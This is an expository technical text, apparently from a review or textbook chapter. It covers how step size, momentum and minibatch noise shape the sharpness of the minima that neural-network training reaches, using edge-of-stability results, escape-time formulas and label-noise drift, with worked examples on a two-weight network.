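The limit determines where descent can't settle, but Cohen and colleagues found that, in real networks, full-batch descent also tends to move towards the limit and then stay there. They trained a network with two hidden layers of 200 units on 5,000 CIFAR-10 images. With a step size of 2/600, the sharpness rose almost continuously, which they call progressive sharpening, but never reached the limit of 600. In a larger image classifier, trained with steps small enough to approximate a continuous path, sharpness rose from 6.3 to a peak of 2,227.6. To stay below the limit throughout, ordinary gradient descent would need a step size below about 0.0009.

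With η = 0.01, the sharpness of the smaller network reached the limit of 200 partway through training. The weights then began to oscillate along the steepest direction, with growing amplitude, as the quadratic approximation predicts. About 215 steps later the loss spiked. But training didn't diverge. It entered a regime called the edge of stability, in which the loss kept falling over long stretches, with short-term rises, while the sharpness hovered at or just above 200.

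Cohen and colleagues then tested whether the step size was limiting the sharpness. They trained at a step size of 2/200 until the sharpness levelled off, then cut the step size to 2/300. The sharpness immediately started rising again and stopped only at the new limit of 300. Reducing the step size late in training therefore lets the weights move into sharper regions that the larger steps kept them out of.

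Sharpness rose less in wider networks, in shallower networks and on easier tasks. With cross-entropy, it usually dropped at the end of training, because the loss curves less as the network's predictions become more confident. Jastrzębski and colleagues had already conjectured much of this picture in 2020 from experiments with SGD. Cohen and colleagues didn't know why progressive sharpening occurs, and they didn't claim that lower sharpness improves generalisation.

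The two-weight network doesn't reproduce the long hovering phase. Once training reaches the valley floor, the gradient is zero, so nothing pushes the weights towards sharper minima. The run from (4, 0.26) ended with a sharpness of 2.4, far below its limit of 10. In *Understanding Edge-of-Stability Training Dynamics with a Minimalist Example*, Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2022) note that matrix factorisation and two-layer networks often end with a larger gap between the sharpness and its limit of 2/η. They construct a different simple function on which training ends with a sharpness just below that limit.

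### Why training does not diverge

Damian and colleagues explain the hovering by a feedback loop they call self-stabilisation. It depends on the third derivatives of the loss, which a quadratic approximation leaves out. Let S be the sharpness, y = S − 2/η its excess over the limit, and x the displacement along the steepest direction. The loop then runs as follows:

1. **Sharpness rises.** Following the gradient increases S by about ηα per step, where α = −∇L·∇S is positive during progressive sharpening.
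2. **Oscillations grow.** The steepest direction has curvature 2/η + y, so x becomes −(1 + ηy)x. Once y is positive, x changes sign at every step and grows.
3. **The oscillations push sharpness down.** The third-order term in the loss adds ½x²∇S to the gradient, so each step also moves the weights in the direction of −∇S. The change in y is now η(α − ½βx²), where β = ‖∇S‖². Sharpness falls once |x| exceeds √(2α/β).
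4. **Stability returns.** When y becomes negative, the oscillations shrink. The push against sharpening fades with them, and the cycle starts again.

Step 3 works because the push depends on x², so it has the same direction on both sides of the valley. In the two-weight network, the loss at a fixed distance from the valley floor is lower where the valley is wider, so a downhill step from either side also moves the weights towards the wider part.

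The equations in steps 2 and 3 have the same form as the classic predator-prey model. As sharpness rises, the oscillations grow, and the larger oscillations then reduce the sharpness. Damian and colleagues show that, averaged over the cycle, training approximately minimises the loss subject to S ≤ 2/η. Training continues to make ordinary progress in other directions.

The derivation assumes progressive sharpening instead of explaining it, and allows only one unstable direction at a time. Training often has several, which makes each oscillation difficult to follow. *Understanding Optimization in Deep Learning with Central Flows* (2024) avoids this difficulty by modelling the path of the weights after averaging out the oscillations. In the one-direction case above, oscillations with mean square size σ² add an average push of −½σ²∇S to the motion. Sharpness stays at the limit if this push cancels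 progressive sharpening, which requires σ² = 2α/β. We can therefore describe the averaged path without knowing where each oscillation is in its cycle.

These averaged paths, called central flows, accurately predicted long training runs, including runs with adaptive optimisers, which rescale the step for each weight. But they require so much computation that they are feasible only for small networks on small datasets. The predictions also become less accurate at larger step sizes, and the method may not work well with ReLU units, whose kinks violate the smoothness assumption.

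### The edge under minibatch noise

In minibatch training, λmax often levels off far below 2/η, or doesn't level off at all. Andreyev and Beneventano proposed tracking a different quantity in *Edge of Stochastic Stability* (2024), the batch sharpness:

BS = average over minibatches of (g_Bᵀ H_B g_B) / ‖g_B‖²

where g_B is the minibatch gradient. This is the curvature of the minibatch loss in the direction of the minibatch's own step. In vanilla SGD, it rises during training and then hovers around 2/η.

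Batch sharpness can be much larger than λmax. For the earlier pair of examples with curvature 2 along perpendicular directions, λmax is 1. But with a batch size of 1, each step runs along the steep direction of the example it uses, so the batch sharpness is 2. In this case, when batch sharpness reaches 2/η, λmax is only 1/η.

Andreyev and Beneventano proved that SGD on a quadratic is unstable if batch sharpness exceeds 2/η by any fixed margin. SGD can also be unstable when batch sharpness is below 2/η. In one dimension all gradients lie on the same line, so batch sharpness is the mean curvature h (counting a zero gradient as zero curvature). With η = 0.1 and h = 10, it is half of 2/η, yet in the earlier calculation batches smaller than 4 could be unstable in the mean-square sense. The theorem alone therefore doesn't predict that batch sharpness hovers near 2/η in networks, which is an empirical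 finding.

Momentum changes the limit in opposite directions for large and small batches. It replaces the gradient with a running sum v ← βv + g_B, and each step subtracts ηv from the weights. Andreyev, Ananthkumar and colleagues (2026), in *Momentum Further Constrains Sharpness at the Edge of Stochastic Stability*, found that batch sharpness levels off near

- 2(1 + β)/η for large batches, and
- 2(1 − β)/η for small ones.

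At the common setting β = 0.9, the first is 3.8/η and the second 0.2/η. Without momentum, both would be 2/η.

Momentum changes the effective step size according to how successive gradients add up. When full-batch descent becomes unstable, the gradient changes sign at every step, so past gradients partly cancel. The sum 1 − β + β² − … equals 1/(1 + β), which reduces the effective step from η to η/(1 + β). With noisy minibatches, the slow part of the gradient keeps its sign over many steps. The sum 1 + β + β² + … equals 1/(1 − β), so the effective step is η/(1 − β), or 10η when β = 0.9.

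The exact one-dimensional limit derived by Andreyev and colleagues contains both effects:

1/η_max = h/(2(1 + β)) + s²/(2hB(1 − β))

With h = 10 and s² = 400, momentum of 0.9 raises the full-batch limit on the step size η from 0.2 to 0.38 but lowers the limit for batches of 4 from 0.1 to 0.019.

To test whether instability holds batch sharpness at its plateau, Andreyev and colleagues changed settings in the middle of training. In small-batch runs with β = 0.9, they raised the step size, raised the momentum or reduced the batch size. Each change made the loss spike, after which batch sharpness settled at a lower level. Changes in the opposite direction restarted progressive sharpening. Reducing the batch size is especially informative because it leaves the full-batch landscape, and hence λmax, unchanged at that moment, so λmax can't have triggered the spike.

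These experiments used squared-error loss, two datasets of small photographs and networks no larger than ResNet-18. Typical CIFAR-10 training falls between the two momentum regimes, where neither simple formula applies. No theorem directly links batch sharpness to instability under momentum.

Perturbing the weights during training lowers the limit further. Ghosh, Cong and colleagues (2025), in *Variational Learning Finds Flatter Solutions at the Edge of Stability*, averaged the gradient over several randomly perturbed copies of the weights and derived a sharpness threshold that is always below 2/η and drops with larger perturbations or fewer copies. Their theorem guarantees only that the average loss decreases when sharpness is below this threshold, but measured sharpness tended to hover near it. For SAM, Deng and Pang (2026), in *On the Implicit Flatness Bias of Sharpness-Aware Minimization*,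 used several approximations for the gradient noise to derive an upper bound on λmax that falls as the perturbation radius grows. Across 900 image classifiers, λmax was consistently smaller at larger radii, but too large a radius could reduce test accuracy.

### Testing the quadratic approximation on a language model

All these limits come from quadratic approximations, so their relevance depends on how long such an approximation stays accurate. Meterez, Nair and colleagues (2026) tested this in *A Defense of the Quadratic Model*, using a language model with 150 million weights, excluding its embedding layers. They saved the model after every tenth of training. From each saved point, they trained for another tenth on a quadratic approximation of the loss that used the Gauss–Newton matrix instead of the full Hessian. They then evaluated the resulting weights on the real model.

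The approximation worked well late in training. From the checkpoint 90% of the way through, it predicted the fall in loss to within 10% for between 8.4% and 10% of the training budget, depending on batch size. From checkpoints in the first third of training, it stayed that accurate for at most 0.3% of the budget. It also did much worse when the step size stayed constant instead of decreasing during training.

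Meterez and colleagues then multiplied the step size η and batch size B by factors between ¼ and 4 to see which combinations made the quadratic model diverge. Most of training took place within a factor of 2 of the stability boundary. At batch sizes of 1 and 64 sequences, the boundary depended on the noise scale η/B, so instability came mainly from noise. At 1,024 sequences, it depended only on η, as in full-batch descent.

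Halving both η and B made some stable settings unstable. Mean-square theory rules this out, because halving both lowers η and leaves η/B the same. The instability suggests that some runs are stable only in the weaker Lyapunov sense, as with the batches of 3 in the earlier example.

Meterez and colleagues removed the 1% most extreme sequences from the stability test, because otherwise almost every setting diverged after a single large spike. Their result conflicts with that of Cai and colleagues, also from 2026, who found that small-batch training was not at the edge in models of up to 1.7 billion weights. Meterez and colleagues attribute the disagreement partly to the short length of Cai's tests, which ran for at most 50 steps and so covered very little data when batches were small.

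The language model was also trained with the Adam optimiser, which rescales each weight's step. The stability limit therefore applies to the Hessian after the same rescaling, so training near that limit doesn't imply that the ordinary λmax is low. A fixed quadratic can't show the weights moving into flatter regions, because its curvature never changes. Meterez and colleagues take the quadratic's accuracy late in training as a sign that noise does little to reduce curvature by then.

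### What the limit leaves open

Instability rules out some minima but doesn't determine which of the others descent reaches. In the two-weight network with η = 0.2, that depends on the starting point. Full-batch descent from (1, 0) ends at a minimum with sharpness 2.2, and from (2, 0) at one with sharpness 4.3, both below the limit of 10.

The limit also doesn't determine where a run goes after leaving a sharp region. The run from (4, 0.26) settled near (0.73, 1.38). A run from (4, 0.27) with the same step size settled in a different basin, near (−0.82, −1.22) on the other branch of minima. Minibatch noise can also move a run between basins, by a different mechanism that the next section covers.

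In larger networks, progressive sharpening often raises sharpness to the limit set by the step size, so the step size can predict the final sharpness. But a vast number of weight settings share the same sharpness. Andreyev and colleagues compared small-batch SGD with and without momentum, matching the effective step sizes. The two runs levelled off at about the same λmax, but their weights followed different paths and stayed apart.

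Excluding a minimum does not necessarily exclude the function it computes. The limit rules out (4, ¼) but allows (1, 1), which computes the same function. A function is excluded entirely only if every weight setting that computes it is too sharp. This may happen in practice. Wu, Wang and Fazel fitted a ReLU network with 1,000 hidden units to 30 noisy data points on a curve. Larger step sizes produced functions with fewer straight pieces, so the step size affected the function as well as the scale of the weights. Whether such functions generalise better depends on the data and the kind of network.

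## How minibatch noise moves training from one basin to another

The step size rules out minima that are too sharp, but many others remain. Full-batch descent with stable steps stays in the basin where it first settles, whereas minibatch noise can push the weights through the region of higher loss that separates it from another basin. The time this takes depends on the noise's strength and direction, and on how both change as the loss rises along the way.

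### The covariance of minibatch noise

The covariance matrix of the minibatch gradient describes both the size and the direction of the noise. For B examples drawn independently, it is

C(w) = (1/B) · [(1/N) Σᵢ ∇ℓᵢ∇ℓᵢᵀ − ∇L∇Lᵀ]

The variance of the noise along a unit vector v is vᵀCv. At a minimum, ∇L is zero, so C is the empirical Fisher matrix divided by the batch size B.

Each step of SGD adds noise with covariance η²C to the weights. If we measure training time as t = η × (number of steps), the noise added over a stretch of length t has covariance

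(t/η) · η²C = t · (η/B) · C₁

where C₁ = BC is the covariance of a single example's gradient. As before, the noise scale η/B sets the overall strength, while C₁ sets how the noise varies with direction. For small steps, Huang and Deng write SGD as a random process in continuous time:

dw = −∇L dt + √(η/B) · C₁^(1/2) dW

Here dW is white noise, which has the same strength in every direction and is independent from one moment to the next. The approximation omits momentum, which multiplies the noise scale by 1/(1 − β). It also omits the effects of finite step size, which occur in full-batch descent too and outweigh the noise at very large batch sizes. To the next order in η, descent follows the gradient of L + (η/4)‖∇L‖² instead of L, which biases it slightly toward regions with small gradients.

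### Why the noise is stronger in steep directions

With squared error, let rᵢ be the network's error on example i and gᵢ the gradient of its output. The example's loss gradient is then rᵢgᵢ, and at a minimum

C₁ = average of rᵢ² gᵢgᵢᵀ, while G = average of gᵢgᵢᵀ

G is the Gauss–Newton part of the Hessian. A direction is steep when moving along it changes many outputs, and this also makes the individual gradients large in that direction. If the squared errors are unrelated to the directions gᵢ, C₁ is the mean squared error times G, or 2L·G.

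In the two-weight network with targets 1.2 and 0.8 and single-example batches, the noise variance across the valley is 0.04 × 2 = 0.08 at (1, 1) and 0.04 × 16.06 = 0.64 at (4, ¼).

Many theories drop the factor 2L and assume that C equals H/B. Xie, Sato and Sugiyama (2020), in *A Diffusion Theory for Deep Learning Dynamics*, justify this for cross-entropy by equating the gradient covariance with the Fisher matrix, and the Fisher matrix with the Hessian. In a three-layer network trained on MNIST handwritten digits, they found a correlation of up to 0.999 between the entries of C and those of H/B.

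Zhang, Yang and Tu (2026), in *On the Superlinear Relationship between SGD Noise Covariance and Loss Landscape Curvature*, show why the noise covariance can't be strictly proportional to the Hessian in general. Doubling the loss function doubles the Hessian but quadruples the covariance. The Fisher argument for proportionality also requires the network's probabilities to match the training labels exactly. Each training image has one fixed label, so the network would have to give that label a probability of 1, which a softmax reaches only with infinite weights.

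Their own argument compares two minibatches and pairs each example with a similar one of the same class. If the input a to a fully connected layer changes by Δa, the layer responds as if its weight matrix W had changed by (WΔa)aᵀ/‖a‖². Swapping one example for the other is thus equivalent to a small change δ in the weights, and it changes the gradient by about hᵢδ, where hᵢ is the Hessian of one example's loss. Squaring these differences and averaging gives

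C ∝ (1/B) · average of hᵢ², whereas H = average of hᵢ

The square gives extra weight to the examples with the steepest loss. Zhang and colleagues found that, within single fully connected layers, the noise variance along a principal direction with curvature λ was proportional to λ^q, where q was close to 1 for squared error and reached about 1.4 for cross-entropy. At q = 1.4, a direction with 100 times the curvature has about 630 times the noise variance. They prove that q must lie between 1 and 2 if no hᵢ has a negative eigenvalue.

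Cross-entropy has the higher exponent because examples with large curvature tend to line up with the steepest directions of the whole network. Replacing each example's largest eigenvalue with the average lowered q towards 1. The exponent also varies between layers, so no single power law describes a whole network.

### From Kramers' formula to SGD

The physicist Hendrik Kramers calculated in 1940 how long a particle shaken by heat takes to leave a valley. Let a be the minimum, b the saddle on the way out, ΔL = L(b) − L(a) the barrier height and D the strength of the white noise. In equilibrium, the probability density is proportional to e^(−L/D), so the particle is e^(ΔL/D) times less likely to be found near b than near a. In one dimension, the mean escape time is

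τ = 2π / √(L″(a) · |L″(b)|) · e^(ΔL/D)

Sharpness affects only the prefactor of the escape time. If one valley is four times as sharp as another and has the same barrier, the particle leaves it in half the time. In many dimensions, L″(a) becomes the determinant of the Hessian H at a. The escape time is then proportional to 1/√det H, and hence to the volume of the valley's low-loss ellipsoid. With white noise and equal barriers, the particle therefore stays longer in valleys of larger volume.

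Xie and colleagues replaced the constant D by ηC/2, which is ηH/(2B) under their assumption about the covariance. The noise now has one strength near the minimum and another near the saddle, so they divide the climb between the two:

τ = (2π/|H_be|) · exp[ (2BΔL/η) · ( s/H_ae + (1 − s)/|H_be| ) ]

The symbols have these meanings:

- τ is the mean escape time, measured as the step size times the number of steps.
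- ΔL is the barrier height, B the batch size and η the step size.
- e is the direction in which the weights leave the valley.
- H_ae is the curvature at the minimum in that direction, and H_be is the curvature at the saddle, which is negative.
- s is a number between 0 and 1 that depends on the path. It is the share of the climb to which the noise strength at the minimum applies.

Suppose 2BΔL/η = 10, s = ½ and |H_be| = 1. The exponent is 10 if the curvature at the minimum is 1, and 6.25 if it is 4, so SGD leaves the sharper minimum e^3.75 ≈ 43 times sooner. Under white noise, it would leave only twice as soon. Doubling the batch size raises the factor of 43 to about 1,800. It also makes escape from the flatter minimum about 22,000 times slower, so a large-batch run may never leave either minimum in practice.

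The derivation assumes that the loss is quadratic near the minimum and the saddle, and that the noise is weak compared with the barrier. If there are several ways out of a basin, the total escape rate is the sum of their rates. In simulations on an artificial test function, escape times followed the predicted dependence on sharpness, batch size and step size, with correlations above 0.99.

The formula fails for the two-weight network. A saddle at the origin separates the two branches of minima, and the curvature there in the escape direction is −1, so the formula predicts that SGD crosses in a finite time. But a step on an example with error r multiplies a + b by exactly 1 − ηr, so as long as ηr stays below 1, a + b never changes sign and SGD never crosses. (In the previous section, the run from (4, 0.27) changed branches because ηr exceeded 1.) Every example's gradient is zero at the origin,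 so there is no noise there. The curvature at the origin comes entirely from the second derivatives of the output, which don't contribute to the noise. White noise would still be present at the origin and would eventually carry the weights across.

### Escape when the noise depends on the loss

For squared error, the noise shrinks as the loss falls. Mori, Ziyin and colleagues (2021) account for this in *Power-law escape rate of SGD* and find that the escape rate depends on the ratio L(b)/L(a) rather than the difference L(b) − L(a).

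A one-dimensional calculation shows where the ratio comes from. With C = 2Lh/B, where h is the curvature, the noise strength is D = ηhL/B. Kramers' exponent adds up the rise in loss divided by the noise strength along the way:

∫ dL/D = (B/(ηh)) ∫ dL/L = (B/(ηh)) · log[L(b)/L(a)]

The escape time is therefore roughly proportional to [L(b)/L(a)]^(B/(ηh)), which is a power law instead of an exponential. Suppose B/(ηh) is 2 and the loss at the saddle is 0.1. If the loss at the minimum falls from 0.001 to 0.00001, the barrier height rises by only 1%, but the escape takes 10,000 times as long because there is hardly any noise near the minimum to push the weights uphill. The full formula of Mori and colleagues also depends strongly on the number and typical size of the outlier eigenvalues, and they use it to explain why SGD tends to reach flat minima with few steep directions.

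*Dynamic of Stochastic Gradient Descent with State-Dependent Noise* (2020) assumes that the noise variance grows with the loss. It finds that the time to escape a basin then grows polynomially with the barrier height, rather than exponentially as it does under constant Gaussian noise.

In 2019, Simsekli and colleagues modelled minibatch noise as α-stable with α below 2, which means that the probability of a jump larger than z falls only as z^(−α) and the variance is infinite. Such noise can move the weights out of a valley in one jump, so the escape time depends mainly on the valley's width and hardly on the height of the barrier. The average wait for a jump longer than m grows as m^α. Their paper, *On the Heavy-Tailed Theory of Stochastic Gradient Descent for Deep Neural Networks*, reports that the noise was heavy-tailed in every configuration tested and that larger minibatches had very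 little effect on α.

Xie and colleagues object that Simsekli's team pooled the noise values for all weights into a single distribution. If some weights have far noisier gradients than others, the pooled distribution has heavy tails even when the noise in each weight is Gaussian. Xie and colleagues instead measured how the gradient varied between minibatches and found this variation close to Gaussian for batches larger than 16. Pooling would also explain why batch size barely affected α, since a larger batch shrinks every variance by the same factor and leaves the shape of the pooled distribution unchanged.

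The accounts differ mainly in what they assume about the noise along the escape path:

| Account | Assumed noise | What the escape time mainly depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Kramers | Gaussian, equally strong everywhere | Exponential in ΔL/D |
| Xie and colleagues | Gaussian, proportional to curvature | Exponential in BΔL/η, divided by curvature |
| Mori and colleagues | Proportional to curvature and to loss | A power of L(b)/L(a) |
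| Simsekli and colleagues | Infinite variance, the same in all directions | A power of the valley's width |

Huang and Deng describe the dispute over heavy tails as still active. They note that noise that grows with the loss can produce heavy tails by itself. In language models, they add, the cause may be the data, because a few words are very common and most are rare. For squared error, the noise's dependence on the loss follows from the gradient, so Mori's assumption is the more realistic one. Most classifiers use cross-entropy, for which neither Mori's derivation nor exact proportionality between C and H holds.

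### The batch-size experiments

Before researchers had these formulas, Keskar and colleagues found that the large-batch solution in one network was about 25 times as sharp as the small-batch one. They concluded that large batches lack the noise needed to leave sharp basins.

Hoffer and colleagues, in *Train longer, generalize better*, instead attributed the lower accuracy of large-batch runs to fewer updates. Geiping, Goldblum and colleagues (2021) report in *Stochastic Training Is Not Necessary for Generalization* that Hoffer's team reduced the gap by adjusting the step size, the number of updates and the way batch normalisation groups the data.

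Assuming that the noise is equally strong in all directions, Jastrzębski and colleagues linked the flatness of the final minimum to the ratio of step size to batch size, η/B. This suggests raising the step size in proportion to the batch size to keep the noise scale fixed, as Goyal and colleagues did for large batches.

The rule can't hold indefinitely, because the stability limit 2/η still applies. Geiping and colleagues calculate that going from batches of 128 to all 50,000 CIFAR-10 images would require raising the step size from 0.1 to 39. Full-batch descent would then be stable only where the curvature is below about 0.05. A milder rule, which scales the step size with the square root of the batch size, gives a step size of about 2. Shallue and colleagues found that large-batch training often works once the step size and momentum are tuned separately, but Smith and colleagues still found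 a clear accuracy gap after searching for the best step size.

These experiments show that batch size affects where training ends up, but comparing only the endpoints can't show when or how the noise changed the outcome.

### Valley hopping and freezing

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Noise-Driven Exploration and Transient Freezing Select Flat Minima in Stochastic Gradient Descent*, looked for the moment when SGD settles into a solution. They trained a network on MNIST with batch size B = 50 and learning rate η = 0.05. At a series of times during training, they copied the weights and trained each copy with full-batch gradient descent. Without minibatch noise, each copy descended within the valley it was already in, so its endpoint showed which valley SGD was in at that point.

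On average over 20 runs, the later a copy was made during SGD training, the flatter its endpoint and the lower its test loss, until both sharpness and test loss roughly levelled off. If SGD had stayed in its first valley throughout, the endpoints should have been much the same.

Yang and colleagues measured flatness as the reciprocal of the geometric mean of the ten largest Hessian eigenvalues. They acknowledge that this measure changes when layers are rescaled, but argue that rescaling affects all the copies in a similar way. Differences in confidence could also explain part of the trend, since cross-entropy curvature falls as confidence rises.

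To find when the hopping stopped, they compared which test images the endpoints got wrong. The similarity of two endpoints is the number of images that both misclassify, divided by the number that at least one misclassifies. If each gets 100 images wrong and 80 of these are the same, the similarity is 80/120, or 0.67. Reordering the hidden units changes the weights but not the errors, so it doesn't affect this measure. The freezing time is the earliest time after which all copies lead to endpoints highly similar to one another. In most settings, the freezing time came no later than the point where the network first classified every training image correctly.

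This test detects changes in the function the network computes, but such changes don't prove that SGD crossed a barrier. Separate runs from the same starting point ended in different clusters, with higher loss on the straight lines between them. However, a curved low-loss path may still connect the clusters, and noise can also move the weights within a connected region of low loss.

Yang and colleagues then varied the step size from 0.002 to 0.1 and the batch size from 10 to 500, with 20 runs per setting. The freezing time, multiplied by η to make it comparable across settings, increased with η/B. Noisier settings also produced endpoints that were farther apart and flatter on average. Test accuracy hardly varied. The best of the 20 runs improved with stronger noise, but that can happen just because the runs were more spread out, so these experiments are better evidence about flatness than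 about generalisation.

#### The two-valley model

A simple model explains why later freezing should lead to flatter solutions. In this model, y measures the progress of training, and x runs across two valleys separated by a ridge. At each y, the valleys are equally deep, but the right one is flatter by a fixed ratio γ. As y increases, both valleys become flatter and the ridge becomes higher. The noise covariance is proportional to the Hessian, so the noise is weaker in the flatter valley.

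What matters for escape is the scaled barrier, the barrier height divided by the local noise strength. Call it u₁ in the flatter valley and u₂ in the sharper one. Because the noise is weaker in the flatter valley, u₁ = γu₂. From the average time to climb to the ridge on each side, Yang and colleagues derive the chance of being in the flatter valley at a fixed stage of training:

P = 1 / [1 + (1/γ) · erfi(√u₂)/erfi(√u₁)]

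where erfi(z) = (2/√π) ∫₀ᶻ e^(t²) dt, a function that grows very fast. With γ = 4 and scaled barriers of 2 and 8, the two values of erfi are about 3.8 and 643. P is then 1/(1 + 0.0015), or about 0.999. If the noise were equally strong in both valleys, the scaled barriers would be equal and P would be 1/(1 + ¼) = 0.80. Noise that follows curvature therefore raises the chance of being in the flatter valley from 0.80 to about 0.999.

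Both numbers are slightly too high. The formula treats every arrival at the ridge as a crossing, but the weights can fall back, and the two sides differ in how often this happens. Integrating the team's stationary density over each valley gives 0.67 and 0.998, so the effect of curvature-dependent noise is, if anything, larger than the formula implies.

At a fixed stage of training, stronger noise weakens the preference for the flatter valley. Doubling the noise halves the scaled barriers to 1 and 4, and P falls from 0.999 to 0.978. This is consistent with the experiments, where noisier settings led to flatter solutions, because the final choice depends on P at the moment of freezing, when escapes become too slow to keep up with the changing landscape. With stronger noise, freezing happens at a larger y, where the barriers are higher and the preference is stronger. By the team's approximation,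 doubling the noise multiplies the final odds of the flatter valley by 2^((γ − 1)/2), which is about 2.8 for γ = 4.

The team then started 1,000 simulated runs in each valley. Stronger noise again delayed freezing and made runs more likely to end in the flatter valley. Both valleys are stable throughout, so this preference doesn't depend on the stability limit. But the team assumed that the valleys are equally deep, that the barriers rise, and that noise is weaker in the flatter valley. The model shows how freezing could select flat solutions, while the evidence that networks behave this way comes mainly from small-scale training on MNIST.

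### Training without minibatch noise

If minibatch noise were essential for finding solutions that generalise, full-batch descent should do worse however carefully one tunes it. Geiping and colleagues tested this by training a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with all 50,000 images in every batch. They improved the method in stages:

| Training method | Updates | Validation accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| SGD, batches of 128 | 117,000 | 95.70% |
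| Full batch, same settings | 300 | 75.42% |
| Longer training, gentler step-size schedule | 3,000 | 87.36% |
| Clipping added | 3,000 | 93.85% |
| Gradient penalty added, step size doubled | 3,000 | 95.54% |
| Penalty computed on smaller blocks | 3,000 | 95.68% |

Clipping shortens the gradient whenever it exceeds a set length, which prevents very large steps. Longer training and clipping together closed about nine tenths of the gap, and by then the training loss was close to SGD's. Most of the original gap therefore came from poor optimisation, and at most the last two percentage points could reflect a difference in which solution training selects.

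The gradient penalty closed this remainder. It divides the training set into fixed blocks and adds

(η/4) · average of ‖g_B‖²

to the loss, where g_B is the gradient on one block. The average splits into two parts:

average of ‖g_B‖² = ‖∇L‖² + average of ‖g_B − ∇L‖²

The second part is the variance between blocks, which is the trace of the noise covariance, so the penalty pushes the weights towards places where minibatch noise would be weak. Since this noise grows with curvature, such places also tend to be flat. Adding the penalty to ordinary SGD raised accuracy only to 95.81%, as expected if SGD already had much the same bias.

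The first runs still used random crops and flips of the images. To remove this randomness too, the team made a fixed dataset with ten altered versions of every image. Full-batch training then reached 95.11%, against 95.20% for SGD. Adding simple random noise to the untuned full-batch gradient was not enough to match SGD. It gave 61.41% with additive noise and 79.25% with multiplicative noise.

Good generalisation on CIFAR-10 therefore doesn't require random sampling or noise-driven escapes from sharp basins. But the deterministic method penalises the same variance that drives those escapes, so that variance may still affect which solution training reaches. Full-batch training also needed ten times as many passes through the data, so SGD is more practical even when both reach the same accuracy.

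Vyas and colleagues found that minibatch noise mattered little in single-pass training, where the network sees each example only once. Every minibatch is then new data, so its gradient is an unbiased estimate of the gradient of the expected loss on unseen examples. A network can't lower this loss by memorising a fixed training set, so noise isn't needed to steer it away from solutions that memorise. The result limits how widely the noise explanation applies, but it doesn't show what noise does when a network passes over the same small dataset hundreds of times, as in the experiments on MNIST and CIFAR-10.

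## How noise moves weights among connected minima

Minibatch noise can change the outcome of training by pushing the weights along a valley of connected minima, without crossing a barrier, after the training loss has almost stopped falling. According to *What Happens after SGD Reaches Zero Loss?* (Li, Wang and Arora, 2021), this drift takes about 1/η² steps when the step size η is small, whereas crossing a barrier takes a number of steps exponential in 1/η.

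### The drift in the two-weight network

Suppose each step draws a fresh noisy target, 1 + σ or 1 − σ with equal probability. Let r be the residual, the output ab minus that target. One step of SGD changes a to a − ηrb and b to b − ηra. Adding and subtracting the two gives

a + b ← (1 − ηr)(a + b)

a − b ← (1 + ηr)(a − b)

and multiplying these shows that the rule for full-batch descent also holds for each noisy step:

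a² − b² ← (1 − η²r²)(a² − b²)

As long as |ηr| < 1, every step with a nonzero residual r shrinks the imbalance a² − b², whatever the sign of r. On the valley floor the sharpness is √((a² − b²)² + 4), so the drift leads to the flattest minimum on the branch, where a = b.

With η = 0.1 and a root-mean-square residual of 0.5, each step removes on average 0.25% of the imbalance, so the imbalance halves in about 280 steps. After four halvings, or about 1,100 steps, the weights have moved from (4, ¼) to roughly (1.27, 0.79), and the sharpness has fallen from 16.1 to 2.2.

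Noise that points straight across the valley can still move the weights along it. If two successive steps have opposite residuals, with ηr equal to 0.05 and then −0.05, together they multiply both weights by 1 − 0.05² = 0.9975. This takes (4, ¼) to (3.990, 0.2494) and lowers the product to 0.995. Descent then returns the product to 1 along a curve of constant a² − b², raising the small weight much more than the large one and ending near (3.990, 0.2506). Because a² − b² stays constant during this descent, the imbalance lost in the two noisy steps is not restored.

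The drift continues only while the residual is nonzero. If the target is always 1, the residual goes to zero and the weights stop wherever they reach the floor. When labels conflict, ordinary minibatches keep it from vanishing. With the earlier pair of targets, 1.2 and 0.8, and single-example batches, the residual stays near 0.2 in magnitude and the imbalance halves in roughly 1,700 steps at η = 0.1. Full-batch descent averages the two residuals to zero, so the weights don't drift.

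### What label-noise SGD minimises

Label-noise SGD adds fresh random noise to the labels at every step. Blanc and colleagues proved in 2020 that it lowers the trace of the Hessian near a minimum. Their analysis covered about η^(−1.6) steps, where η is the learning rate, and over those steps the trace falls by an amount of order η^0.4. That amount vanishes as η goes to zero, so the result establishes the direction of the drift but not its endpoint.

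Li and colleagues extended the analysis to η^(−2) steps. They separate a fast motion from a slow one:

1. Label noise kicks the weights off the valley floor and descent pulls them back. These balance within about 1/η steps, at a typical distance of order √η from the floor.
2. The displacement averages to zero, but its square doesn't. Because the valley's width changes along its length, the squared displacement produces an average push of order η² per step towards the wider part.
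3. Nothing pushes back along the floor, so the small pushes add up to a fixed distance after about 1/η² steps.

As η goes to zero, the weights follow the equation

dw/dt = −(σ²/4) · P∇trace(H)

for single-example batches. One unit of t is 1/η² steps, and P keeps only the part of the gradient that runs along the floor. In the two-weight network this equation shrinks a² − b² in proportion to e^(−σ²t), the same rate as the exact calculation.

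The proof assumes that the loss is smooth, that the minima form a smooth surface with positive curvature in every direction perpendicular to it, and that descent from nearby points reaches the surface. It also uses the fact that the noise covariance equals σ² times the Hessian, a special property of label noise under squared error.

Other noise gives other results. For white noise, Li and colleagues derive a random walk along the floor plus a push that lowers the product of the nonzero eigenvalues instead of their sum. In the two-weight network, white noise has no long-run preference for a = b. The weights spend equal time in each doubling of a, because each doubling contains the same area of low loss. (Changing curvature along a low-loss path can also produce a force between separately trained solutions, which the next section covers.)

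Damian, Ma and Lee (2021), in *Label Noise SGD Provably Prefers Flat Global Minimizers*, dropped the requirement that η go to zero. They showed that label-noise SGD approximately follows gradient descent on

L(w) + (ησ²/B) · R(w), with R = −(1/2η) Σᵢ log(1 − ηλᵢ/2)

where λᵢ are the Hessian's eigenvalues. For small steps, R is a quarter of the trace. For larger ones, each eigenvalue's contribution grows faster than in proportion, by the factor 1/(1 − ηλ/2) in its slope.

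In the two-weight network, this factor arises because the noise makes the output fluctuate, which raises the mean squared residual from σ² to σ²/(1 − ηh/2), where h is the sharpness. At η = 0.1 and h = 10, the mean squared residual doubles, so the imbalance shrinks twice as fast as the small-step formula predicts. As ηλmax approaches the stability limit of 2, the largest eigenvalue dominates R, so the regulariser shifts from penalising the trace to penalising λmax.

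Their theorem requires smooth outputs, a step size below the stability limit by a fixed margin, and a gradient that isn't too small compared with the loss near the minima. Training must also start close to a minimum where the loss is almost zero. For fixed σ and B, SGD then comes near an approximate stationary point of the regularised loss within about η^(−2) to η^(−2.5) steps. This point need not be the flattest minimum, or even a minimum. Momentum strengthens the penalty by the same factor as it increases the noise scale.

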